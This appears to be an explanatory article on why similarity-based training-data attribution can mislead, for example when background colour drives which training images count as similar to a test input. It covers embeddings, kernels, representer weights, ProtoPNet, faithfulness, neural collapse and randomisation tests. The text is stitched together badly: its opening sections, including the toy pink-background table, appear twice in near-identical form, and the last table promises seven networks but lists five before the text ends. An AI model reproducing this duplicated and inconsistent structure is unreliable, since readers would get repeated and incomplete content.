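# Shortcut reliance in similarity-based attribution methods for neural networks

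## What is similarity-based attribution, and what does it mean for it to rely on a shortcut?

Similarity-based attribution explains a neural network's output by pointing to training examples that resemble the input. It is one branch of training-data attribution, which scores each training example by how much it matters to a particular model output. If a network labels a photograph "dog", the method finds the training images that the network represents most similarly to the photograph and presents them as grounds for the label. But a network can represent two images similarly for a trivial reason, such as a shared pink background, which may or may not have affected its decision.

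### Embeddings and closeness

An image classifier takes the pixel values of a picture and returns one score per class. The class with the highest score is the prediction. The network computes these scores through a series of layers, each of which multiplies the numbers it receives by weights, adds offsets and applies a simple nonlinear function, such as one that replaces negative values with zero. The weights and offsets are the network's parameters. Training adjusts them in many small steps using gradients. A gradient gives, for each parameter, the rate at which an output, or an error computed from it, changes as that parameter changes.

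For any input, every layer produces a list of numbers, its activations. That list, treated as a vector, is the layer's embedding of the input. The last embedding before the output has a special position, because each class score is a weighted sum of its entries. Similarity-based attribution scores a training example by how close its embedding is to the test input's embedding. (Other methods compare the parameter gradients that two inputs produce, the neural tangent kernel among them.)

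*Evaluation of Similarity-Based Explanations* (Hanawa, Yokoi and colleagues, 2020) compared three common measures of closeness between vectors. The dot product multiplies two vectors entry by entry and adds up the results. Euclidean distance is the straight-line distance between them. Cosine similarity is the dot product divided by the product of the vectors' lengths, so it depends only on the angle between them. It is 1 when they point in the same direction and 0 when they are at a right angle.

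Suppose an embedding has two entries, one that rises with dog-like shape and one that rises with the amount of pink. A photograph of a dog on a pink background has the embedding (3, 4). The training set contains one photograph of a vase in front of a pink wall and another of a large dog on grass.

| Compared with (3, 4) | Vase on pink, (0, 4) | Dog on grass, (8, 0) |
|---|---|---|
| Dot product | 16 | 24 |
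| Euclidean distance | 3 | 6.4 |
| Cosine similarity | 0.8 | 0.6 |

Distance and cosine similarity pick the vase, while the dot product picks the dog only because 8 is a large number. Hanawa and colleagues found the same effect on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, where several dot-product scores kept selecting a few training images with unusually long vectors, regardless of their class.

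Much of the literature combines the choice of vector and the choice of measure in a kernel, a function that returns the similarity between two inputs as an inner product of their feature vectors (for ordinary vectors, a dot product). If the feature vector is the last embedding, the result is the final-layer kernel, which the literature calls the conjugate kernel. In *Faithful and Efficient Explanations for Neural Networks*, Engel, Wang and colleagues (2023) normalise this kernel, which makes it the cosine similarity of the last embeddings. They also test an embedding kernel, which sums the inner products of embeddings over several layers. In their experiments, the embedding kernel was sensitive to background pixels.

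### From similarity to an explanation

The simplest similarity-based explanation is a row of training images. Hanawa and colleagues define the explanation as the training example with the highest relevance score for the test input and its predicted label. The reader is meant to conclude that the network predicted "cat" because similar training images were cats. Current work on language models also uses training examples as explanations. *Compact Example-Based Explanations for Language Models* starts from methods that rank the whole training set, then evaluates selections of 1, 5, 10 or 25 examples, because a person can only take in a limited number.

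## What is similarity-based attribution, and what does it mean for it to rely on a shortcut?

Similarity-based attribution explains a neural network's output by pointing to training examples that resemble the input. It is a branch of training-data attribution, which scores each training example by how much it matters to a particular model output. If a network labels a photograph "dog", the method finds the training images whose internal representations in the network are most similar to the photograph's, and presents them as grounds for the label. But two images can have similar representations for a trivial reason, such as a shared pink background, which may or may not have affected the network's decision.

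### Embeddings and closeness

An image classifier takes the pixel values of a picture and returns one score per class, and the class with the highest score is the prediction. The network computes these scores through a series of layers. Each layer multiplies its inputs by weights, adds offsets and applies a simple nonlinear function, such as one that replaces negative values with zero. The weights and offsets are the network's parameters. Training uses gradients to adjust them in many small steps. A gradient gives, for each parameter, the rate at which an output (or an error computed from it) would change if that parameter changed slightly.

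For any input, every layer produces a list of numbers, its activations. That list, treated as a vector, is the layer's embedding of the input. The last embedding before the output has a special position, because each class score is a weighted sum of its entries, plus an offset in many networks. Similarity-based attribution scores a training example by how close its embedding is to the test input's embedding. (Other methods compare the parameter gradients that two inputs produce, the neural tangent kernel among them.)

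*Evaluation of Similarity-Based Explanations* (Hanawa, Yokoi and colleagues, 2020) compared three common measures of closeness. The dot product multiplies two vectors entry by entry and adds up the results. Euclidean distance is the straight-line distance between them. Cosine similarity is the dot product of two vectors divided by the product of their lengths, so it depends only on the angle between them. It is 1 when they point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles.

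Suppose an embedding has two entries, one that rises with dog-like shape and one with the amount of pink. A photograph of a dog on a pink background has the embedding (3, 4). The training set contains a vase in front of a pink wall and a large dog on grass.

| Compared with (3, 4) | Vase on pink, (0, 4) | Dog on grass, (8, 0) |
|---|---|---|
| Dot product | 16 | 24 |
| Euclidean distance | 3 | 6.4 |
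| Cosine similarity | 0.8 | 0.6 |

Distance and cosine similarity pick the vase, while the dot product picks the dog only because 8 is a large number. Hanawa and colleagues found the same effect on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, where several scores based on dot products repeatedly selected a few training images with unusually long vectors, regardless of their class.

Much of the literature combines the choice of vector and the choice of measure in a kernel, a function that returns the similarity between two inputs as an inner product of their feature vectors (a dot product, for ordinary vectors). The final-layer kernel, also called the conjugate kernel, uses the last embedding as the feature vector. In *Faithful and Efficient Explanations for Neural Networks*, Engel, Wang and colleagues (2023) normalise this kernel, which makes it the cosine similarity of the last embeddings.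 They also test an embedding kernel, which sums the inner products of embeddings over several layers and was sensitive to background pixels in their experiments.

### From similarity to an explanation

The simplest similarity-based explanation shows the training images most similar to the test input, and the viewer concludes that the network answered "cat" because similar images were cats. Recent work on language models also uses training examples as explanations. *Compact Example-Based Explanations for Language Models* (2026) starts from methods that rank the whole training set, then evaluates selections of 1, 5, 10 or 25 examples, which are few enough for a person to read.

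A row of neighbours leaves out how much each one counts. Yeh, Kim and colleagues (2018), in *Representer Point Selection for Explaining Deep Neural Networks*, supplied weights by rewriting the class score as a sum over the training set. Their theorem needs a penalty $\lambda\lVert\Theta\rVert^2$ on the final layer's weights $\Theta$, and a network at a stationary point, where the gradient of the penalised training loss is zero. Setting that gradient to zero and solving for the weights gives $\Theta = \sum_i \alpha_i f_i^\top$, where $f_i$ is the last embedding of training example $i$. The coefficient $\alpha_i$ is $-\frac{1}{2\lambda n}$ times the derivative of that example's loss with respect to its class scores, with $n$ the number of training examples. Multiplying by the test embedding $f_t$ yields the scores:

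$$\Phi(x_t) = \sum_i \alpha_i \, f_i^\top f_t$$

Each training example therefore contributes its weight times a dot product. A positive contribution raises the class score and a negative one lowers it, and Yeh and colleagues call the corresponding examples excitatory and inhibitory. In one of their cases, a network mistook an antelope for a deer. The most inhibitory training images showed antelopes next to other animals and were labeled as the other animal.

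The toy example shows how the weights can change an attribution. Let the dog score be the first entry of the embedding, so that the output weights are (1, 0) and the dog on pink scores 3. Coefficients of 0 for the vase and 1/8 for the dog on grass reproduce this score (0 × 16 + 1/8 × 24 = 3). The vase therefore contributes nothing, even though it is the nearest neighbour by two of the three measures. In a realistic training set, if the decision does not depend on pink, the pink parts of all the terms must sum to zero, but the individual parts need not be zero, and the largest terms may still belong to pink images.

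Engel and colleagues generalise the weighted sum to any kernel $\kappa$. They approximate the network with a kernel surrogate model, a linear model on the similarities between an input $x$ and all $N$ training examples. The attribution of example $i$ for class $c$ is $W_{c,i}\,\kappa(x, x_i) + b_c/N$, where $W$ and $b$ are the surrogate's fitted weights and offsets. The attributions add up to the surrogate's score for the class. In their visualisations, no small group of examples dominated that total, and they conclude that showing only the top-ranked images is potentially misleading. They concede that a surrogate can closely match a network's outputs without "reasoning" as the network does.

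A third approach builds the similarity comparison into the network itself, so it needs no surrogate. *This Looks Like That* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2018) introduced ProtoPNet, a classifier for 200 bird species that compares parts of a photograph with learned prototypes, ten per species. Convolutional layers turn the photograph into a 7 × 7 grid of embeddings, one per patch. For each prototype, the network computes the squared Euclidean distance $d^2$ to every patch, converts it to a similarity score $\log\frac{d^2+1}{d^2+\epsilon}$, where $\epsilon$ is a small constant, and keeps the highest score. Smaller distances give higher scores. Each class score is a weighted sum of the scores kept for the prototypes. Training also moves each prototype onto the nearest patch from a training image of its own class, so the prototype can be shown as a piece of a real photograph. For one clay-coloured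 sparrow, the head prototype of its own species scored 3.954 and that of Brewer's sparrow 1.447.

### Two kinds of shortcut

*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) defines shortcuts as decision rules that do well on standard benchmarks but fail under harder conditions. For example, if most of the dogs in a training set were photographed in one studio with a pink backdrop, a network may learn to treat pink as a sign of dog. This is a shortcut in the model, because the cue predicts the label in the training data and drives the network's decision, but fails on photographs taken elsewhere. A shortcut in the explanation is a different fault, in which the cue drives the similarity score even though the network's decision does not depend on it.

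An embedding can carry pink even if the decision makes no use of it. Walker, Humayun and colleagues (2026) explain how in *The Linear Centroids Hypothesis*, with a lemma about networks built from ReLU units, which replace negative values with zero. Two groups of inputs may separate cleanly in the activations of some layer, and a later layer may still send both to the same output, for instance because its weights are zero. The output weights (1, 0) in the toy example discard pink in this way. Walker and colleagues call such unused features "spurious", a word that elsewhere usually means a cue that correlates with the label without defining it.

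For a dog on a pink background that the network labels correctly, there are four possibilities.

| | Neighbours share the pink background | Neighbours do not share it |
|---|---|---|
| Dog score depends on pink | Correct finding: the neighbours display a shortcut in the model | Missed: there is a shortcut in the model and the neighbours give no sign of it |
| Dog score does not depend on pink | Misleading: a shortcut in the explanation | Correct: pink is absent from the decision and from the explanation |

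A method that uses only embeddings cannot distinguish the two cells in the left-hand column. Suppose two networks share every layer except the last. The shape-driven network has output weights (1, 0) for dog, and the pink-driven network has (0, 1), so its dog score is just the amount of pink. If any score above 2 counts as "dog", both label the test photograph correctly, with scores of 3 and 4. Their embeddings are identical, so their nearest neighbours are too, and the pink vase ranks first for both by cosine similarity. The vase is a correct finding for the pink-driven network, which would also classify the vase as a dog, but it is misleading for the shape-driven network.

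Replacing the photograph's backdrop with grass can show which score depends on the backdrop. The embedding moves from (3, 4) to (3, 0), so the shape-driven score stays at 3 and the pink-driven one drops from 4 to 0. Another option is to use a similarity measure that takes the model's decision into account. *NObSP* (2026) retrieves the training examples whose contributions to the predicted class are most alike, rather than those with similar raw activations. In a crude version of this idea, multiplying each toy embedding by the output weights (1, 0) turns the vase into (0, 0), which removes it as a candidate match.

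Real networks train their last layer together with the others, so there is some reason to expect a cue that drives the decision to be prominent in the last embedding. Pink neighbours are therefore probably some evidence of a shortcut in the model. The strength of that evidence depends on how often embeddings reflect the background whether or not the model relies on it, and recent measurements suggest that they do so readily. *Rethinking Post-hoc Debiasing of Large Pretrained Models* (Mertia, Bhutra and colleagues, 2026) studied the embeddings of a frozen pretrained encoder on UrbanCars, a benchmark in which the background and a second object both correlate with the vehicle class. Two images with the same class and background had a mean cosine similarity of 0.630. Changing only the background lowered it to 0.589, and changing only the class lowered it to 0.584. Among all pairs of images from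 different classes, 18.1% shared a background or a second object; among the 986 pairs that passed a high similarity threshold, 94.8% did.

Those figures show that similarity follows the background, which puts this case in the left-hand column but doesn't determine the row. The upper row is more likely, because a plain linear classifier on the same kind of frozen embeddings reached 81.18% accuracy overall but 38.71% on its worst group of images, so its decisions seem to have relied on the same cues. A retrieval example in *Rectified LpJEPA* (2026) is harder to place. Given a photograph of a tabby cat in front of a laptop, a very sparse version of the model retrieved only laptops, but it retrieved cats once the background was removed. The network had learned its features without labels, and a search for neighbours involves no class decision that the laptop could have influenced.

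The missed shortcut in the upper right has occurred in practice. Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues (2021), in *This Looks Like That... Does it?*, retrained ProtoPNets after applying heavy JPEG compression to the training images of 100 of the 200 bird species. Compressed test photographs of those species matched their prototypes strongly, but match scores fell sharply for the uncompressed versions, which look almost the same to a person. Accuracy fell as well. The networks had come to depend on compression artefacts, but the display still paired one bird part with another. Although ProtoPNet computes its decision from these similarities, the pictures did not show what the similarities were based on.

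### Faithfulness and plausibility

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish faithfulness from plausibility, which people often conflate. Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reflects what the model's output depends on, and plausibility is how convincing the explanation looks to a person. An explanation can have either without the other. For example, the pink vase is an implausible explanation for a "dog" classification, but it is a faithful one for the network that relies on pink.

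Five images of dogs on pink backgrounds can create the opposite problem. A viewer will credit the dogs for the similarity, when it may come entirely from the backgrounds. The images can't show which is responsible, and more images of the same kind would not help. Jacovi and Goldberg argue more generally that people cannot judge faithfulness by inspection, because if they already understood the model they would not need the explanation. They also distrust an explanation's usefulness to users as evidence that it is faithful. They imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would learn to accept the answers with highlighted content words and perform better, though the highlights have no connection to how the model decides.

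This makes the usual praise for example-based explanations hard to accept without qualification. *A Survey on Interpretability in Visual Recognition* (2025) calls them highly intuitive and credits them with exposing the evidence that the model used. The first claim is fair, and Hanawa and colleagues cite a 2003 report by Cunningham, Doyle and Loughrey that similar cases give users more confidence in a prediction than a list of contributing features does. But an explanation shouldn't raise users' confidence if the neighbours are unfaithful, and *A Theoretical Framework for AI Models Explainability with Application in Biomedicine* (2022) warns that such an explanation may mislead users about how the model behaves. Prototype networks have had this problem too. *Pixel-Grounded Prototypical Part Networks* (Carmichael, Lohit and colleagues, 2023) found that the heat maps in earlier work appeared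 to pick out parts of an object when the networks were using the entire image.

Faithfulness therefore needs its own tests, but researchers have not yet agreed on one. Nobody can observe a network's decision process directly, so they rely on proxies. According to *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), these proxies rest on different assumptions and lead to conclusions that vary across tasks and models. Jacovi and Goldberg expected no method to pass every test, and argued that researchers should ask how faithful an explanation is for particular models and inputs. On that view, nearest neighbours could be a decent guide to a classifier's decisions on images with plain backgrounds but a poor one on images with pink backgrounds.

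## Why can background colour decide which images count as similar?

### The puppy on a pink background

A real experiment produced a case similar to the pink-background examples so far. In 2023 Engel and colleagues compared six kernels on a ResNet18, an 18-layer convolutional network that another group had trained on CIFAR-10 and that classified 93.07% of the test images correctly. For each of eleven test images, they showed the five most similar training images under each kernel. One test image shows a small puppy on a pink background, looking at the camera, and the network correctly labelled it a dog. Many of the training images shown for it were also dogs looking at the camera. Under the embedding kernel, which uses many layers, many of the images instead had pink centres.

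Engel and colleagues call this kernel "consistently sensitive to background pixel values", but add that their choice of layers may be responsible. The evidence for this sensitivity is thin. It comes from looking at rows of five small pictures, and only one of the eleven captions, the puppy's, connects the embedding kernel with a background. For three other test images, they describe the neighbours as varied, which they take as a possible weakness of this kind of display. The neighbours of a bird flying in a blue sky included many birds flying in blue skies, so both the object and the background matched, and this example can't show which one mattered.

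The comparison also includes no test in which the pink changes and the dog score is measured again. The pink neighbours may therefore be a shortcut in the explanation or a correct finding about the model. But all six kernels used the same trained network, so the pink neighbours must owe something to the way the embedding kernel combines that network's activations. (They did not spoil the kernel as the basis for a surrogate model, which followed the ResNet18's outputs almost as closely as the best surrogate in the comparison.)

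### How large layers dominate the sum

Engel and colleagues took the embedding kernel from earlier work by Akyürek and colleagues. Let $\lambda_\ell(x)$ be the output of layer $\ell$ for the input $x$, written as one long vector. For $L$ layers, they print the kernel with a normalising factor in the denominator:

$$E(x, x') = \frac{\sum_{\ell=1}^{L} \lambda_\ell(x)\cdot\lambda_\ell(x')}{\sqrt{\sum_{\ell=1}^{L} \lVert\lambda_\ell(x)\rVert^2\,\lVert\lambda_\ell(x')\rVert^2}}$$

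Researchers partly choose what counts as a layer, since they can record the activations after the multiplication by weights, after the offsets or after the nonlinear function. For the ResNet18, Engel and colleagues recorded them at 49 points. Three come before the first of the network's four stages, and eleven lie in each stage: the output of the stage, the outputs of its two blocks, and the outputs of the convolutions and normalisation steps inside those blocks. The last two are the average-pooling step, which produces the final embedding, and the ten class scores. Four of the 49 vectors are duplicates, because the output of each stage in a ResNet18 is also the output of its second block. Engel and colleagues describe the selection as a balance between completeness and computing time, and suggest that later work study its effects.

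The choice of layers matters because they do not contribute equally to the total. A dot product grows with the lengths of both vectors, so if activations are three times as large in one layer as in another, that layer contributes nine times as much when the angle between the vectors is the same. A unit in an early layer depends on only a few neighbouring pixels, which is enough to detect a colour or an edge but not a dog. If early layers have the largest activations, colour will have a large effect on the total.

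Suppose a kernel uses one early layer and one late layer. Every image's embedding has a squared length of 900 in the early layer and 100 in the late layer. One training image has the same background as the test image, and another shows the same kind of object.

| | Same background | Same object |
|---|---|---|
| Cosine in the early layer | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| Cosine in the late layer | 0.2 | 0.9 |
| Cosine of the two layers joined into one vector | 0.83 | 0.54 |
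| Average of the two cosines | 0.55 | 0.70 |

Joining the layers ranks the background match first, because the early layer supplies 90% of the squared length and therefore gets 90% of the weight. The background match's combined similarity is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.83. Averaging the cosines instead gives each layer half of the weight, and the object match ranks first. With these cosines, the background match ranks first whenever the early layer's share of the weight is above 7/11, or about 64%.

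Early layers in a ResNet18 could easily pass that mark, because their embeddings have many more entries. Each stage after the first halves the height and width of the grid of positions and doubles the number of values at each position, so its embeddings have half as many entries as the previous stage's. If a typical entry were the same size in every layer, the first two stages would hold 80% of the squared length of all four (8/15 plus 4/15). Averaging the cosines would reduce their weight to 50%, because they contain half of the sampling points, and that is below the point where the order flips. Real activations differ in size from layer to layer, and Engel and colleagues don't give the lengths of the layers' embeddings, so the calculation makes their suspicion about layer choice plausible but can't confirm it.

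There is also an oddity in the printed formula. The cosine of all the layers joined together would have the denominator

$$\sqrt{\sum_{\ell}\lVert\lambda_\ell(x)\rVert^2}\;\sqrt{\sum_{\ell}\lVert\lambda_\ell(x')\rVert^2}$$

The printed version multiplies the two squared lengths within each layer before summing. This gives a smaller number whenever at least two layers are active in both images, so an image compared with itself scores more than 1. In the two-layer example it scores 1000/905.5, or about 1.10, and with 49 layers of equal length it would score 7.

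The order in the example stays the same, with 0.92 for the background match and 0.60 for the object match, because every image there has the same lengths. The order could change if the lengths differed. For a training image with the lengths reversed (100 in the early layer and 900 in the late one), the printed denominator falls to 424, while the cosine's denominator stays at 1000. This more than doubles the image's score only because its activations are large in different layers from the test image's. The printed formula may be a misprint. In either version, the numerator is an unnormalised sum, so the layers with large activations dominate it.

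### How much of the picture the background covers

The background would still have an advantage if all layers had equal weights, because it usually covers more of the picture than the object does. Of the 49 recorded embeddings, 47 are grids with a list of values at each position. The dot product of two such grids is the sum of the dot products at matching positions, so a region's contribution grows with its area.

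Suppose an object covers the central 16 positions of an 8 × 8 grid and the background covers the other 48. Each position holds a vector of length 1, and the dot product of two images' vectors at the same position is 1 if the images show the same thing there and 0.2 if they don't. An image with the same background but a different object then has a cosine similarity of (48 × 1 + 16 × 0.2)/64 = 0.8, while one with the same object but a different background has (16 × 1 + 48 × 0.2)/64 = 0.4. The background match scores twice as high even if the network represents the object well.

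Location makes this worse because the sum compares each position in one image with the same position in the other. A dog that stands further to the left, or turns its head, no longer lines up with the dog in the test image, but a plain pink background lines up with any other plain pink background wherever the dog stands. By this reasoning, plain backgrounds should cause more trouble than cluttered ones, whose details would also have to line up. The puppy image fits that prediction, but one image is not enough to test it.

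Average pooling replaces the grid with the mean over all positions, which removes the dependence on location but not on area. In the 8 × 8 example, the background still supplies three-quarters of the values in the mean. Its larger area gives it more influence on the mean unless the units in the last grid respond weakly to backgrounds, as they may well do if training has made them respond mainly to objects.

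### Why simple features take up more of the embedding

A simple cue can dominate the similarity even in a single layer that has no grid. Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024), in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, showed this with networks that had to compute two features equally well. The input was a list of zeros and ones. One output had to indicate an easy feature, the value of one input, and another had to indicate a hard feature, whether the sum of four other inputs was odd. In the main experiments, the researchers repeated the easy value across four inputs so that both features used the same number of inputs. The remaining inputs were noise.

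The two features were statistically independent, so knowing one was no help in predicting the other. A network with four hidden layers learned both and made no errors on new data. Lampinen and colleagues then measured how much of the variation in the last hidden layer each feature explained. They subtracted the mean from the activations $\phi(x)$ and fitted a linear regression that predicted them from the feature's value $f(x)$. The share of variance explained is

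$$R_f^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum_i \lVert W f(x_i) - \phi(x_i)\rVert^2}{\sum_i \lVert\phi(x_i)\rVert^2}$$

where $W$ holds the fitted regression weights. They fitted the regression on one set of inputs and computed $R_f^2$ on another. The easy feature explained far more of the variance than the hard one. Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Representation biases*, a follow-up that draws out the consequences for neuroscience, give the shares as over 50% and around 5%.

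These shares largely determine which inputs will look similar. Suppose the centred embeddings are scaled so that their average squared length is 1, the two features lie in separate directions, and everything else averages out. Sharing the easy value then adds 0.5 to two inputs' expected dot product, and differing on it subtracts 0.5. The hard feature adds or subtracts only 0.05. An input that shares only the easy value with the test input therefore has an expected dot product of 0.45 with it, while one that shares only the hard value has −0.45.

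The hard feature can completely control an output and still have almost no effect on a similarity score, because the last layer can put large weights on the direction that carries it. Lampinen and colleagues confirmed that both directions affect the outputs. Shifting the activations along the easy feature's direction flipped the network's answer about that feature for every test input without changing any answer about the hard one. Shifting them along the hard feature's direction flipped only the answers about the hard feature, except that an extremely large shift, more than was needed to flip them, disturbed both.

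Lampinen and colleagues also plotted the embeddings with t-SNE, which lays out points on a plane so that close neighbours stay close. With one easy feature, the hard feature was still partly visible in the plots. Once the network had learned enough easy features, the hard one became difficult to find, while the easy ones formed clear clusters. Photographs offer many easy features to match, such as colour, brightness and contrast, so they probably resemble the case with several easy features more closely.

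The other result comes from representational similarity analysis, which measures how similarly a network represents each pair of inputs, then compares those measurements across networks. Lampinen and colleagues report in the 2025 paper that a network trained on both features looks very similar to one trained only on the easy feature, and very different from one trained only on the hard feature. Networks trained only on the hard feature don't even look particularly similar to each other. In the 2024 experiments, cosine distance gave much the same pattern as Euclidean distance, so normalising the vectors doesn't seem to solve the problem.

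### The role of learning order

Networks tend to learn simple features first, so these features could dominate either because they are simple or because they come first. To separate the two explanations, Lampinen and colleagues trained some networks on the hard feature until they had mastered it, then added the easy one. This narrowed the gap between the features, but the easy one still explained more variance. When the networks learned both features together, the easy feature's share of the variance kept growing long after they had mastered it, and it grew most while they were improving on the hard one.

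Part of the remaining gap arises because a network can compute a hard feature in more than one way. To compute "A or B, but not both", for example, it can check whether at least one is true and then rule out the case where both are, or it can detect "A without B" and "B without A" separately and combine the results. These methods produce different patterns in the activations, and the regression on the final answer misses some of them. Lampinen and colleagues therefore also counted the variance explained by every possible pattern of the inputs behind the hard feature. A large gap remained in networks that had learned both features together, but it disappeared in those that had learned the hard feature first, where the hard feature sometimes explained slightly more variance than the easy one. Explaining the gap therefore requires both learning order and the variety of possible computations.

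How much of the embedding a feature takes up also depends on how often it occurs. Of two equally difficult features, one present in half of the training examples explained more variance than one present in a tenth, even though the networks computed both perfectly. A background colour that appears throughout a dataset should therefore take up more of the embedding than a rare one. Pink is presumably rare in CIFAR-10, so frequency probably doesn't explain the puppy's neighbours.

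### Does this apply to background colour in photographs?

Colour is about as easy to detect as a visual feature can be, since a single pixel can reveal it, while recognising a dog requires combining many pixels. But the networks in these experiments had to output the easy feature, and a CIFAR-10 classifier has no output for "pink". The results therefore show that one useful feature can crowd out another in the embedding, but not that a feature the network never uses will do the same. A linear readout could recover the easy feature from the last hidden layer of an untrained network with at least 98% accuracy, which hints that an unused feature might at least be present in the embedding. A simple cue can evidently pass through several layers of random weights, so it would be absent after training only if training removed it.

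In experiments with images, the dominant property varied with the network's architecture. Lampinen and colleagues generated pictures of single objects in ten colours, ten textures and ten shapes, and trained networks to report all three properties. In plain convolutional networks, colour explained the most variance at the final pooling layer and, by a smaller margin, in the layer before the output. In ResNets of the same type as in the puppy case, shape dominated the embeddings, although colour was still the easiest property to learn. Lampinen and colleagues suggest that residual connections, which add a block's input to its output, may favour properties that extend over a larger area.

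With three objects in the picture, and with two-way instead of ten-way answers, both types of network favoured colour and texture over shape, and nearly all of the differences had faded by the layer before the output. None of these experiments varied the background colour. They give little support to the idea that a ResNet18's late layers must contain a lot of information about background colour, and they make the early layers and the background's large area more likely explanations for the pink neighbours.

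Lampinen and colleagues describe the bias in 2025 as fairly general, since it mostly persists across architectures, optimisers and forms of regularisation. The 2024 experiments contain an exception besides the ResNets. Networks fully trained with the common optimiser Adam and moderate dropout, which switches off random units during training, slightly favoured the hard feature. The 2025 paper largely re-presents the earlier experiments, so it is not an independent replication. Both papers cite a 2024 study by Fel and colleagues, which found broadly compatible patterns under less controlled conditions in ResNets trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. Simpler features also tended to matter more for the decisions of those networks.

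That last finding suggests that the cue the neighbours share may also be the one the network uses to classify images. In ordinary datasets, several features predict the same label, and the network doesn't need them all. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) returns to an extreme case that Shah and colleagues built in 2020. Each image joined a handwritten digit to a photograph, with a 0 always next to a car and a 1 always next to a truck, so either half was enough to find the label. Their networks relied entirely on the digit and gave the same answers when the photograph was changed. Larger networks, ensembles and adversarial training didn't help. The 2026 paper reports that networks can use the photographs, but this conclusion depends on treating the top-ranked components in its spectral analysis as the networks' most important features.

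The amount of training data can also change which feature a network uses. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues, 2026) treats learning as compression, in which a complex feature lengthens the description of the network but can shorten the encoding of the labels. With few examples, the simple shortcut gives the shorter total. With more examples, the shorter label encoding can outweigh the longer description of the network. On a partly synthetic benchmark, networks switched features in the order the theory predicts. More data can also lead a network to pick up complex cues that are unreliable. If the theory holds for photographs, neighbours with pink backgrounds could be a correct finding for a classifier trained on a small dataset and a misleading one for a classifier trained on a much larger one. This is an extrapolation, because Marty and colleagues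 study which features networks use, not the similarity of embeddings.

An imbalance in the embedding can also create a new shortcut in any model built on it. Lampinen and colleagues trained new classifiers on embeddings from networks that had learned both the easy and the hard feature, using labels that the two features predicted equally well. When both were highly predictive, the new classifiers strongly favoured the easy one. A kernel surrogate model that uses an embedding kernel or the final-layer kernel is also a classifier fitted to another network's embeddings, so it could come to rely on background colour even if the network it stands in for does not.

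### What long training removes from the last embedding

The final-layer kernel uses only one layer, so it avoids the problem of layer weighting. In a ResNet18, that layer also has no grid of positions. But long training can make its embeddings too uniform to be informative. A network that already labels every training image correctly can still lower its training loss by pushing the score of the right class further above the others. The class scores are weighted sums of the last embedding, so differences between images of the same class do not help, and the embeddings of those images drift towards a common point. Papyan, Han and Donoho called this neural collapse in 2020.

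Engel and colleagues therefore expected the final-layer kernel to give a test image high similarity scores with all training images of the predicted class. The trace NTK compares gradients from the whole network, and the closest images they displayed for it had more in common with the particular test image than those for the final-layer kernel. They believe neural collapse explains this difference, but the evidence for it comes from the same rows of five images as the pink background observation.

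A nearly collapsed embedding still produces a ranking. Let two images of a class have the embeddings $\mu + \delta$ and $\mu + \delta'$, where $\mu$ is the class mean and the deviations $\delta$ and $\delta'$ are equally long and perpendicular to it. Their cosine similarity is

$$1 - \frac{\lVert\delta - \delta'\rVert^2}{2\left(\lVert\mu\rVert^2 + \lVert\delta\rVert^2\right)}$$

If the mean has length 10 and the deviations have length 0.1, the cosine lies between 0.9998 and 1 for every pair of images in the class. If the small deviations reflect background colour, the five images ranked most similar to the puppy would all be dogs on pink backgrounds, but their scores would exceed those of the other dogs by at most 0.0002. The pictures would look like strong evidence that pink matters, and a reader would need the scores to see that thousands of other dogs are practically tied with them.

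Collapse can only remove information that the outputs do not depend on, and only for classes that the network has trained on. The frozen encoder that Mertia and colleagues tested on UrbanCars had not learned to classify those vehicles, and its embeddings still depended on the background. Lampinen and colleagues' networks had a separate output for each of the two features, so the outputs depended on both. If a classifier's decision ignores pink, long training should weaken pink in its last embedding. Pink neighbours under the final-layer kernel would then be better evidence of a shortcut in the model than pink neighbours under the embedding kernel, provided that the similarity scores differ by more than a tiny amount. Nobody seems to have tested this directly.

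The same process discards differences a user might want to see. Engel and colleagues point out that the steps leading to the last embedding remove information that may be useless for classification but useful for attribution. One of their eleven test images shows a silver car, and the training set appears to contain several crops of the same photograph. Under complete collapse, those crops would score no higher than any other image of a car.

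## Does the similarity score depend on what the network has learned?

Even before training, a network's randomly weighted layers filter and mix pixels into embeddings, so two photographs with pink backgrounds can have similar embeddings before the network has learned anything about dogs. If training barely changes which images count as similar, the neighbours can't explain what the network learned. Hanawa and colleagues tested for this in their 2020 paper (published in 2021), and also checked whether the top-ranked training example belongs to the right class.

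### Comparing a trained network with a random one

*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo et al., 2018) introduced the model randomisation test for saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that matter to an output. Parameters encode what a network has learned, so an explanation that is useful for debugging has to change when the parameters change. For example, a gradient-based explanation of the function $w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$ is the pair $(w_1, w_2)$, which changes when the weights change.

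Hanawa and colleagues adapted the test to rankings of training examples. For each test input, they scored all the training examples with a trained network and again with a randomly initialised one, then computed the Spearman rank correlation between the two sets of scores. The correlation is 1 if the two orders are identical and close to 0 if they are unrelated. They repeated this ten times, with 500 test inputs each time.

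The experiments used six datasets: handwritten digits (MNIST), photographs (CIFAR-10), questions (TREC), news articles (AGNews), and two tables of numerical features (Vehicle and Segment). Hanawa and colleagues trained seven neural networks and six logistic regressions (linear classifiers without hidden layers), each on 423 to 6,000 examples. Most of the networks had 1,000 to 27,000 parameters, which was tiny even for 2020. The exception was MobileNetV2, a convolutional network with 2.2 million.

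They applied the dot product, Euclidean distance and cosine similarity to the raw input, to the last embedding, and to all hidden layers joined into one vector. Raw-input similarity does not use the network, so its correlation is 1 by construction. Five other scores compared gradients of the loss (the training error on a single example), and their correlations were close to 0 on every dataset. The correlations for the embedding scores varied much more. The table shows the cosine results for the seven networks and how often the training example nearest by raw-input cosine belonged to the predicted class.

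| Network | Nearest raw input has the predicted class | Correlation with random network, all layers | Correlation with random network, last layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, small convolutional | 94% | 0.78 | 0.24 |
| Segment, fully connected | 91% | 0.77 | 0.60 |
| TREC, recurrent | 73% | 0.26 | 0.17 |
| Vehicle, fully connected | 66% | near 0 | near 0 |
| AGNews, recurrent | 47% | 0.12 | 0.07 |
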